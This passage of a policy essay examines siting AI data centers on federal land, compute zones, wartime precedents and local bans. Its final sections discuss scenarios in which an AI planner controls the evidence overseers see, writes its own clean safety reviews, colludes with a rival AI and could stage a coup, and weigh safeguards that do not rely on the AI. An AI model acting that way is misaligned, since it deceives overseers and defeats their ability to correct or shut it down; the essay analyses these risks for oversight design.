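| Paducah | Part of a site of about 3,500 acres | 1.8 GW, with 2 GW of gas and up to 2.6 GW of batteries | Brookfield builds and operates | Winning the AI race | Developer chosen; completion due in 2031 |
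| Savannah River | Part of a 310-square-mile site | 1 GW, with 2 GW of power | Amentum would lease in phases | AI leadership and national security | Lease talks announced in July |
| Oak Ridge | Parcels of 95 and 150 acres | Left to bidders | None | The AI race | Proposals turned down for now |

### Military bases

President Trump's July 2025 order on data centers also told the Defense Department to lease land on its bases. By law, the department can lease land that a base doesn't currently need. The lease must promote national defense or serve the public interest, so a military benefit isn't required. Leases normally last up to five years, but the department can allow longer ones. Tenants must pay at least market value, either in money or in services such as electricity for the base. State and local governments may tax a tenant's interest in the property.

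In October 2025 the Air Force offered about 3,100 acres for AI data centers on five bases, including Edwards in California and Davis-Monthan in Arizona. Anthropic notes that the Navy had already finished an environmental assessment in 2024 for a data center at its air station in Lemoore, California, and suggests that later projects could reuse parts of it.

In September 2026, the Army provisionally chose three developers to negotiate long-term leases for commercial power plants, including nuclear ones, at six bases (Patel, 2026, *Army Selects Three Developers for Commercial Power Projects at Six Installations*). The security case is clearer for these plants than for a commercial data center, because a base with its own power plant could keep operating if the public grid failed.

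A military base offers fences, guards and distance from the public. In *AI 2027*, these are much of the appeal of China's zone at Tianwan, and the scenario does not mention any rules being waived there. If the aim is to keep spies away from AI models, a base could provide much of the benefit of a zone without deregulation.

### Public land in the West

The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), part of the Interior Department, manages about 245 million acres, mostly in the West. By September 2026, press reports and a letter from 15 members of Congress had identified about 12 data-center proposals on this land, covering 17,600 acres. A month later, the Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group that opposes the current approach, counted 35 applications covering more than 24,000 acres in Nevada, Utah, Idaho, Arizona, Wyoming and Oregon.

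*New Interactive Map Tracks Data Center Applications in the West* (Groetzinger, 2026) reports that only 17 of the 35 applications appear to be for data centers. Another 13 appear to be for roads, pipelines and power lines, and the other five are unclear. The higher figure therefore partly reflects a broader count. It could still be too low, because the BLM often records an early application as covering zero acres. An application also does not mean that a project has been approved.

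Some of the proposals are very large. Valar Atomics wants to build a data center with small nuclear reactors on more than 9,000 acres in eastern Utah. The Bureau of Land Management is reportedly considering a 3,700-acre campus near Twin Falls, Idaho. Rhea Data has applied to build four million square feet of data center space and a gas plant near Boise (Dawson, 2026, *4 million square foot data center proposed on public land near Boise*).

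Only one project has been approved so far, and it has since lost that approval. Boulder City, Nevada, refused to let a developer, Townsite Solar 2, build a data center on city land, so the company turned to federal land nearby. In 2023 the BLM had granted the company a right-of-way for a solar farm (permission to use public land for that purpose). In June 2026 the BLM amended the grant to allow an 80-acre, 167-megawatt data center instead. Groetzinger (2026) reports in *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?* that the agency held no public comment period and wrote no new environmental review.

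Environmental groups and residents appealed to the Interior Department's appeals board, which halted the project on 1 September. The board thought the challengers would probably show that approving the project without reviewing the data center itself was unlawful, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Appeal Halts Public Lands Data Center in Nevada Before Construction Begins* (2026), a press release from one of the groups. The BLM then asked to reconsider the application, and in October a judge sent it back for a proper review. The project still faced legal and environmental scrutiny in December (KSBY's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* (2026)).

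The developer had avoided a city's veto by making the project subject to federal review instead, much as Anthropic recommends, but the BLM then skipped the review. This delayed the project by at least half a year. The BLM had treated the data center as a modified solar farm and did not rely on any national-security exemption.

A proper review might not settle whether the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) can approve data centers by granting rights-of-way. The Federal Land Policy and Management Act of 1976 lists the permitted purposes of a right-of-way, such as pipelines, power lines and roads. The list doesn't name data centers, so the BLM would probably have to rely on its final category, which covers other facilities "in the public interest". Groetzinger argues that a data center mainly benefits a private company, and that the BLM normally uses leases for commercial projects such as marinas.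 No court has decided whether the final category covers data centers.

Rights-of-way have another drawback for developers. The 1976 act requires a right-of-way to comply with state standards for environmental protection, siting and construction if these are stricter than the federal ones. A developer that chose federal land to avoid state rules could therefore still have to follow some of them under its permit.

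The amount of land requested suggests that land isn't scarce; permission, power and equipment are harder to obtain. The Boulder City project would have used about 2 megawatts per acre. At that density, 24,000 acres could hold 50 gigawatts, roughly what Anthropic expects the whole American AI industry to need by 2028. Real campuses would hold less because they need space for power plants, but another 24,000 acres would take up only 0.01% of the BLM's land.

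### Special compute zones

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, made the proposal closest to a zone for AI. In early 2025 it called for "Special Compute Zones", where companies could quickly build data centers of at least 5 gigawatts, about 50 times the size of the largest AI clusters at the time. Together the zones would eventually supply tens to hundreds of gigawatts. IFP suggested putting them on federal land, at existing nuclear sites or old coal plants, or in areas suitable for geothermal power. Data centers that train AI models can go almost anywhere with enough electricity, but those that answer users' questions work better near their customers.

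The government would help finance new power plants and speed up their permits. In return, AI companies would have to protect their models from theft by foreign governments. IFP argues that companies spend too little on security because a company that slowed down to protect itself against China's best hackers would fall behind its competitors. Tying faster permits to security would give companies a commercial reason to invest in it.

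IFP proposes using the Defense Production Act to speed up permits, though it is doubtful that the act lets the president speed up federal ones. IFP also proposes categorical exclusions from NEPA for federal financing. It doesn't propose lifting pollution limits or labor laws.

The government has adopted about half of this bargain. President Trump's July 2025 order opened federal land, favored gas power and called for new exclusions, all of which IFP wanted. But the order doesn't require companies to improve their security in return. Biden's earlier order, which Trump revoked, included some security requirements, but IFP considered them too weak.

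### Anthropic's proposal for federal leases

In July 2025 Anthropic proposed leasing Defense and Energy Department land in the West for data centers, near Bureau of Land Management (BLM) land where developers could build power plants. It wanted the government to study the typical effects of AI data centers before choosing any sites, so that each project would need only a short additional review. The BLM had already done something similar for solar power on more than 30 million acres.

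Anthropic would go further than faster reviews in a few places:

- Agencies would write national-security exemptions into their NEPA rules, so that large AI training sites could have quicker reviews.
- The government could use the national-security exemption in the Endangered Species Act if it needed to, but only after the usual consultations.
- Congress could pass a narrow NEPA exemption for AI data centers on federal sites.
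- Officials could explore a Clean Air Act exemption for federal contracts, loans and grants.

The last of these would achieve less than it seems to. The exemption concerns a rule that bars companies convicted of certain air-pollution crimes from federal contracts, and it doesn't change any emission limit.

Anthropic thinks the executive branch could do nearly all of this without new laws. Unlike IFP's plan, its proposals for leasing federal land would not require tenants to meet security conditions. This difference is notable because Anthropic could be one of the tenants. The government has since adopted the central idea of leasing Energy and Defense Department land, although the most advanced leases are in Ohio and Kentucky, far from the western BLM land Anthropic had in mind.

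### Freedom cities

Donald Trump proposed "freedom cities" in a campaign video in March 2023. He promised a contest to design up to ten new cities on federal land, and talked about home ownership and reviving industry. The Freedom Cities Coalition, which has ties to a privately run zone in Honduras called Próspera, has since lobbied for the idea. It wants companies in the cities to be able to test drugs or build nuclear reactors without prior approval from federal regulators.

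Supporters have discussed creating zones through interstate compacts approved by Congress, federal enclaves, or an executive order. An enclave would remove much state law, but the state would first have to give up its authority, and federal law would still apply. An executive order can't suspend an act of Congress. Exempting a zone from federal drug or reactor approval would therefore require a new federal law, whichever route supporters chose.

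No freedom city has opened. The proposal is closer than the other two to *AI 2027* in how many rules it would remove, but further from it in purpose. Trump's version didn't depend on a military race and included no security commitments for tenants. Some people evidently want deregulated zones on federal land for reasons unrelated to AI, and a race could give them a more persuasive argument.

### Oak Ridge and Hanford

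The Energy Department often compares its data-center program with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Wright described the 2025 site selection as a step toward "the next Manhattan Project", according to Site Selection's *Investor Watch* (2025). The comparison is partly literal, since one of the parcels offered at Oak Ridge includes the former K-25 plant, which enriched uranium for atomic bombs. The department now promotes several old weapons sites as "American Energy Hubs", according to its *Reuse of Wartime Lands in Volunteer State Launches Nation’s Next American Energy* (2026).

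In October 1942 the Army began taking about 59,000 acres of farmland near Knoxville, Tennessee, for what became Oak Ridge. About 3,000 people had to leave, some with only two weeks' notice, and the government paid roughly $47 an acre. A few months later the government took more than 400,000 acres around Hanford, Washington. Around 1,500 residents had to leave, many within 30 days, and the Wanapum people lost access to land where they had fished and spent winters. Many landowners went to court over the price.

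Hanford's first reactor was running by September 1944, less than a year after work on it began in October 1943. This is probably the best historical evidence that a government can build a new industry in a closed zone within a couple of years. But like the Willow Run bomber factory, the project had nearly unlimited money and came before most environmental laws, so its speed doesn't show how much time waiving those laws would save.

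The Army governed Oak Ridge and Hanford through contractors. At Oak Ridge, a company called Roane-Anderson managed housing, buses and other services for up to 75,000 people. DuPont, and later General Electric, ran Hanford's reactors and the nearby town of Richland. Residents rented their homes from the government and had no elected city council. Guards controlled the entrances to Oak Ridge until 1949. A 1955 law let residents buy their homes. Richland became a self-governing city in 1958 and Oak Ridge in 1959, more than a decade after the war.

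The original reason for the sites, the American fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, had disappeared much earlier. In November 1944, American investigators found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near building one. Production continued, first for the war against Japan and then for the Cold War. The zones in *AI 2027* also remain after the rivalry that led to their creation ends.

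Secrecy hid the damage for decades. In December 1949 Hanford deliberately released radioactive iodine over eastern Washington in an experiment probably meant to help detect Soviet plutonium plants. The public learned about it in 1986. In 1983 the Energy Department disclosed that Oak Ridge had lost or couldn't account for more than two million pounds of mercury, much of it from the 1950s and early 1960s. The department also argued that the Oak Ridge weapons plant was exempt from the national hazardous-waste law, until a federal judge rejected that claim in 1984.

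Formal cleanup agreements and listings followed, starting in 1989. Hanford still has about 56 million gallons of radioactive and chemical waste in underground tanks, and a plant to turn some of it into glass began work only in October 2025. A data center wouldn't leave comparable waste, but AI-run factories that used new chemicals every few weeks might. The risk would be greater if the government kept their processes secret, because neighbors and outside scientists wouldn't know what to test for.

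### Would companies build anyway?

Critics say that companies would build data centers without government help and that national security is a pretext for providing it. Common Dreams' *Trump Pushes AI Data Centers on Public Land* (2026) quotes an expert who calls state tax breaks a windfall for "building what they would build anyway". The same criticism applies to land. Lauren Bogard of the Center for Western Priorities argues that mines and oil wells have to go where the minerals are, but data centers have no such reason to be on public land.

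Several facts support the critics. Most data centers are on private land, and even SB Energy is planning buildings on private land next to a federal site. The Boulder City developer wanted federal land after a city had turned it down, which is a commercial reason rather than a military one. The Paducah announcement cites the AI race but doesn't mention any duty to protect AI models from theft.

IFP replies that American companies might build abroad instead. Gulf states offer cheap energy and enormous investment funds, and a data center there would be easier for foreign spies to reach and harder for the United States to protect. This is a real security concern, though IFP also gives good reasons for companies to stay, including skilled workers and US controls on chip exports. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also estimate that a data center in the United Arab Emirates takes only about two months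 less to build than one in America.

The threat of moving abroad is most convincing for the largest training sites, because few places can supply 5 gigawatts and these sites don't need to be near their users. The threat justifies making it easier to build in the United States, but doesn't explain why that should be on federal land. Building in the United States also doesn't solve the problem of theft, since IFP thinks American data centers are poorly defended against the best foreign hackers. The government could fairly easily answer the charge that national security is a pretext by making strong security a condition of each lease, as IFP proposed. It can still do this for any lease it hasn't signed.

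## Who runs the zone, who can object and who can end it

In *AI 2027*, an AI runs the zones "as central planner". This step of the argument has the weakest real-world counterpart, because federal leases and permits for data centers go to companies with human managers. The AI also advises the officials who could close a zone, so its role affects every later decision about that zone.

### What a central planner would do

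The planner of an industrial zone would decide which factory gets which materials, tell workers what to do, and design the plants.

Allocating materials is hard because each order depends on the others. Suppose a robot takes one tonne of steel to make, and the steelworks wears out one robot for every ten tonnes it produces. To have 1,000 robots to spare, the zone has to build 1,111, because making the 1,111 tonnes of steel they require will wear out 111 robots. A real zone would have millions of such relationships, and they would change whenever a machine broke or a design improved.

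The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the bigger obstacle to central planning is that planners lack local knowledge. A foreman knows which machine is about to fail, but a distant planning office doesn't. Market prices let people act on what they know without reporting it to anyone. An AI that watched every worker and machine could collect much of this knowledge.

The zones in *AI 2027* would also be easier to plan than a country, since they mostly build more factories and can buy from the outside economy at market prices. In this respect they resemble a huge company more than the Soviet Union. But a zone's planner would have some of the power of a government, because it could decide whether its competitors get steel, which an ordinary company can't do.

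Forethought describes how an AI might instruct workers who wear phones with cameras and microphones. The AI would advise each worker in real time, look for improvements across whole factories, and adjust the plans for large projects as people worked. Forethought expects better organization to add more than faster individual work. It acknowledges that workers might lose some freedom in exchange for the gains, and thinks wages might become more equal because workers who follow an AI's directions are easier to replace.

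The AI's designs would be the hardest part of its work for people to check. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5's factory designs are so advanced that an inspector might not be able to tell what a plant was for.

### How far software directs workers today

Warehouses come closest to this. Scanners and headsets direct workers to each shelf and item, and software records how long each task takes. In 2015 the logistics company DHL gave warehouse workers in the Netherlands smart glasses that showed them where to go, and reported that they picked items 25% more efficiently. In October 2025 Amazon presented similar glasses for delivery drivers. These glasses look much like the ones in *AI 2027*, but they guide people through familiar, repetitive jobs, while Agent-5 uses its glasses to teach people to build factories that nobody has built before.

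The measured gains are fairly small. In an experiment at a warehouse run by the Chinese company Alibaba, some workers got their picking lists from a machine and others got theirs from a person, with the same rule producing both. Those who got lists from the machine picked about 16–18% more efficiently, apparently because they thought it was fairer. In another Alibaba experiment, packers often used a larger box than an algorithm recommended. When researchers changed the algorithm to anticipate this, packing time for the affected orders fell by 4.5%. Forethought's tenfold estimate is for a far more capable AI, so these results don't refute it, but they provide little support for it.

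There is also evidence of harm. A Senate committee's majority staff reported in December 2024 that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. They described an internal Amazon study that linked a faster pace of work to injuries. Amazon disputed the report and said the internal study was flawed. Amazon's warehouses differ from others in many ways, so the higher injury rate doesn't prove that software-set targets are the cause. But the risk would probably be greater in a zone, where people would install unfamiliar machines in a hurry.

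Some states regulate this kind of management. Since 2022, California has required large warehouses to tell workers their quotas and has banned quotas that prevent them from taking breaks. It fined Amazon $5.9 million in 2024 for failing to disclose quotas properly, though Amazon denied having fixed ones. In October 2025 the governor vetoed a broader bill that would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire people. If a zone waived the quota law, employers there could push workers to work faster.

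People still decide what a warehouse is for, what equipment to buy and whom to hire. In 2025, Anthropic gave an AI a more managerial job by having Claude run a small shop in its office. Claude found suppliers and set prices, but it sold some items below cost and the shop lost money. AI models have improved greatly since then, but planning an industrial economy is still a much larger task than planning a warehouse worker's route.

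### Why a waiver can outlast its reason

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how a security exception could become permanent. Rivalry between countries and a desperate need for growth lead policymakers to create "a separate legal and regulatory sphere" for AI. The exception gives AI companies an advantage in buying other businesses, so they absorb much of the energy and logistics industries. They then become part of the security state and gain enough political power to protect their position.

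Carvalho illustrates the problem with an episode of the animated series *Love, Death & Robots*, in which a superintelligent yogurt demands a 100-year lease on Ohio and threatens to help China if it doesn't get one. He thinks the yogurt best represents the people who will control AI, rather than the AI itself. He considers his scenario extreme and unlikely, and this part of it holds only if competitors can't catch up with the leading companies cheaply.

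*AI 2027* contains three reasons why nobody ends the waivers. One is that restoring the old rules would threaten almost everyone's income. Investors and many workers own shares, government revenue has grown as quickly as the economy, and most people live on a luxurious basic income.

Officials also depend on the AI's advice. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, almost everyone with access to Agent-5 talks to it for hours every day by December 2027. For senior officials, losing it would soon be as disabling as having to work without a laptop and being abandoned by their best friend. An official who wanted to close a zone would have to do it without the adviser they relied on for everything else.

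The third reason is that Agent-5 controls the evidence its overseers see. A few critics notice that it plays down arguments for actions that would hurt its interests. People ignore the critics because earlier warnings about AI-made bioweapons and stock market crashes didn't come true.

Clean reviews could mislead officials about a zone's safety if the AI writes them. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a zone is dangerous, and believe that each review would catch a dangerous zone half the time. They would lower their estimate to 11% (0.1 ÷ 0.9) after one clean review, and to below 1% after five. But if the AI writes the reviews, a dangerous zone gets a clean one every time, so the estimate should have stayed at 20%.

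### Emergency powers that ended and continued

Real emergency measures don't always last. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, gave the FBI broader power to demand business records. The power had an expiry date, but Congress kept extending it. From 2006 the government secretly used it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. After Edward Snowden revealed the program in 2013, officials said US surveillance programs had helped disrupt more than 50 terrorist plots.

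An independent federal privacy board then examined the classified files and reported in January 2014 that it had found no case in which the phone records program made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, and the broader power lapsed in March 2020. The agencies had controlled most of the evidence, as Agent-5 does, and the expiry dates achieved little until there was a leak and outsiders could check that evidence.

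The national emergency over Iran has lasted much longer. President Carter declared it in November 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but presidents of both parties have renewed the emergency every year since, citing poor relations and the unfinished implementation of the 1981 agreements. It has continued without help from an AI or a group of investors. A president can renew an emergency with a short notice and no vote, so continuing it is easier than ending it.

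Financial interests can also keep a measure in place. Congress introduced wool subsidies in 1954, partly because the military needed wool for uniforms. The military stopped treating wool as a strategic material around 1960, but the payments continued until the mid-1990s. A zone would have far richer supporters than sheep farmers, and its factories would be harder to remove than a subsidy.

### Votes and local bans

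The public backlash in *AI 2027* is against AI in general rather than any local factory. In October 2027, after a newspaper reveals that Agent-4 may be misaligned, 20% of Americans name AI the country's most important problem and Congress issues subpoenas. The White House responds by setting up the committee that later votes to keep using Agent-4. When the zones open in 2028, Agent-5 is managing the economic transition so well that people are happy to lose their jobs.

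In 2026, by contrast, opposition has been strongest near the sites. On 3 November, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centers in ten states, and the industry lost all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven. Four Ohio communities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and five banned all data centers.

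*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters opposed data center development, and that citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures. Earlier votes had similar results. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) cites figures from the election website Ballotpedia showing that 46 of the 47 measures decided in 2026 by the day after the election favored tighter controls.

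Opponents organized many of these towns' votes, so the towns aren't a random sample. Some of the measures were also only advisory. But the opposition extends beyond these towns. Trapnell cites an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centers.

Councils have also acted without a public vote. Nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had paused or banned data centers by October, according to Scripps News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). CalMatters' *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026) counted at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums or bans passed or proposed in California since June. Six days after the election, the council in Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to extend its pause until June 2027.

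*As data center worries grow, here is every US state* (Collins, 2026) found in June that local councils were succeeding in restricting data centers while state bills to do so were struggling. New York imposed its one-year moratorium in July, but *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported in August that governors and lawmakers elsewhere were reluctant to copy it.

Local data center bans have delayed much less construction than their number suggests. They have held up 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, compared with 38 gigawatts due to open in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Many communities pass bans before anyone has proposed a project (Data Center Watch, *Briefing 09/24/2026*, 2026). Most bans are also in metropolitan areas, while about two-thirds of new facilities are going to rural ones (Tilton, *Most Data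 Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, 2026).

Local opposition has blocked or delayed far more projects than the bans alone have, probably because opponents can also stop a project through a zoning refusal, a lawsuit or pressure on the developer to withdraw.

### Laws on advanced AI

Other measures target AI itself. In 2025, California and New York passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would stop companies from deploying advanced AI unless they took part in a federal testing program.

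In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill hasn't become law.

| Measure | Result so far | Could it stop a project on federal land? |
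|---|---|---|
| Local ballot measures | 46 of 47 favored tighter controls | Probably not, if they work through zoning |
| Local moratoria | Nearly 500 | Probably not, but they could block buildings on private land next to the site |
| New York's moratorium | In force for one year | Possibly, if it holds up a state pollution permit the project needs |
| State AI safety laws | Passed in California and New York | No; they mainly require disclosure |
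| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced | Yes, if it covered the AI used there |

Most of the measures that have passed therefore don't apply on federal land, and the bill that would apply everywhere hasn't passed. In November, for example, voters in Boulder City, Nevada, refused to allow data centers on the city's land in the Eldorado Valley, but that vote doesn't apply to the federal land nearby. Opponents had to use federal environmental law to halt the project there.

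Many objections are about electricity bills, water and noise, problems that a rich zone could pay to reduce. If AI made a zone's owners as wealthy as *AI 2027* imagines, they could offer neighbors free electricity and large annual payments. The lack of local protest in the scenario is therefore more plausible than today's votes suggest, but only once the zone is making money, and it would need land and permission before then.

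### Who divides the land in AI 2040

*The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* points out that the preserves in *AI 2040* would cover 99% of the world, whereas only about 18% is protected now. The post raises the question of who would decide "whose neighbourhood gets turned into a fulfilment centre", and finds no existing organization that could do this.

Leaving the decision to the market would favor the rich, because wealthy communities could pay to preserve their surroundings and the factories would go next to poorer ones. Preserves also need constant upkeep. Paths and old buildings decay if people move away, and much of the knowledge needed to maintain them exists only in local people's heads, so an AI can't access it.

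Commenters on the post reply that land may not be scarce. One expects even an early superintelligence to need no more than 1% of the Earth's surface, and probably far less. But 1% of the world's land is about 1.5 million square kilometers, roughly twice the area of Texas. A zone also needs land near minerals, water or a port, and people already live in many of those places.

*AI 2040* doesn't explain what happens to people who refuse to sell. Under current US law the government could take their land for public use if it paid fair market value. The Supreme Court held in 1943 that this price generally excludes any increase caused by the government's own project. An owner who held out could therefore get the price of farmland, even if a neighbor got rich by selling early to an eager company.

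*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a forum post, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes between countries. It discusses a scene in which American regulators want to ban a Chinese company's new training method and Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. The post argues that agreements exist to replace this sort of bargaining, and that neither government would put its economy at a rival's mercy without knowing how they would resolve disagreements. The lack of a procedure would also affect decisions about where the zones go and what they may build.

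In a reply, the AI Futures Project says it debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. It still thinks openness about research combined with case-by-case bargaining would be a significant improvement on the present. That may be true of AI research, where governments bargain with each other, but a family that doesn't want to move has no comparable bargaining power.

### Safeguards that don't rely on the AI

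The main safeguards for a zone are expiry dates, independent inspection, limits on output and human authority to shut it down. *AI 2040* relies mostly on inspection and output limits, while several existing US waivers have expiry dates. If the AI were misaligned, each safeguard would work only to the extent that it didn't depend on the AI's honesty or cooperation.

An expiry date helps if the zone closes automatically unless Congress votes to keep it. The zone's supporters then have to win a vote, whereas a president can extend the Iran emergency alone. But the AI could still persuade legislators to renew the waiver, and the law's expiry wouldn't by itself stop the factories. Expiry dates would be most useful in the first year or two, before officials came to depend on the AI.

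Inspection could work for longer if people measured physical things with their own instruments. Inspectors can count robots, weigh steel shipments and meter electricity without understanding the AI's designs. Using other AIs as inspectors is riskier. *AI 2040* has AIs from different companies and countries watch one another, backed by human monitors. But in *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs secretly cooperate against both governments. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the controls in *AI 2040* could contain AIs at the level of top human experts but wouldn't work on "a true superintelligence".

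If someone can verify compliance, limits on output restrict what a misaligned AI could do, whatever its motives. How much they restrict it depends on the growth rate they allow. *AI 2040* lets robot production quadruple each year. At that rate, a zone that made one million robots in its first year could make 64 million in its fourth and about a billion in its sixth. If growth were limited to 50% a year, it would make fewer than eight million in its sixth. The fourfold limit was partly meant to keep countries in balance, and it would do much less to keep robots from overpowering people.

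Authority to shut down the zone matters most, but it has to include the physical means to do so. In AI 2027's race ending, Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup in December 2027, but it holds back because humans could probably still "pull the plug". The AI Futures Project thinks that was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control.

In *AI 2040*, the US and China can also destroy each other's AI chips if the deal breaks down. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that this would be less stable than nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree about whether an AI had become dangerous. A country might also destroy the chips for some other reason, for example because its own economy depended on them less.

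A government would find it easier to shut down a zone that depended on outside supplies. If the zone drew its power from the public grid, people outside the zone could disconnect it. Many of the largest planned campuses, including the one at Portsmouth, Ohio, will have their own gas plants, but the government could still close the pipelines that supply them. It could do neither if the zone ran on its own reactors or solar panels.
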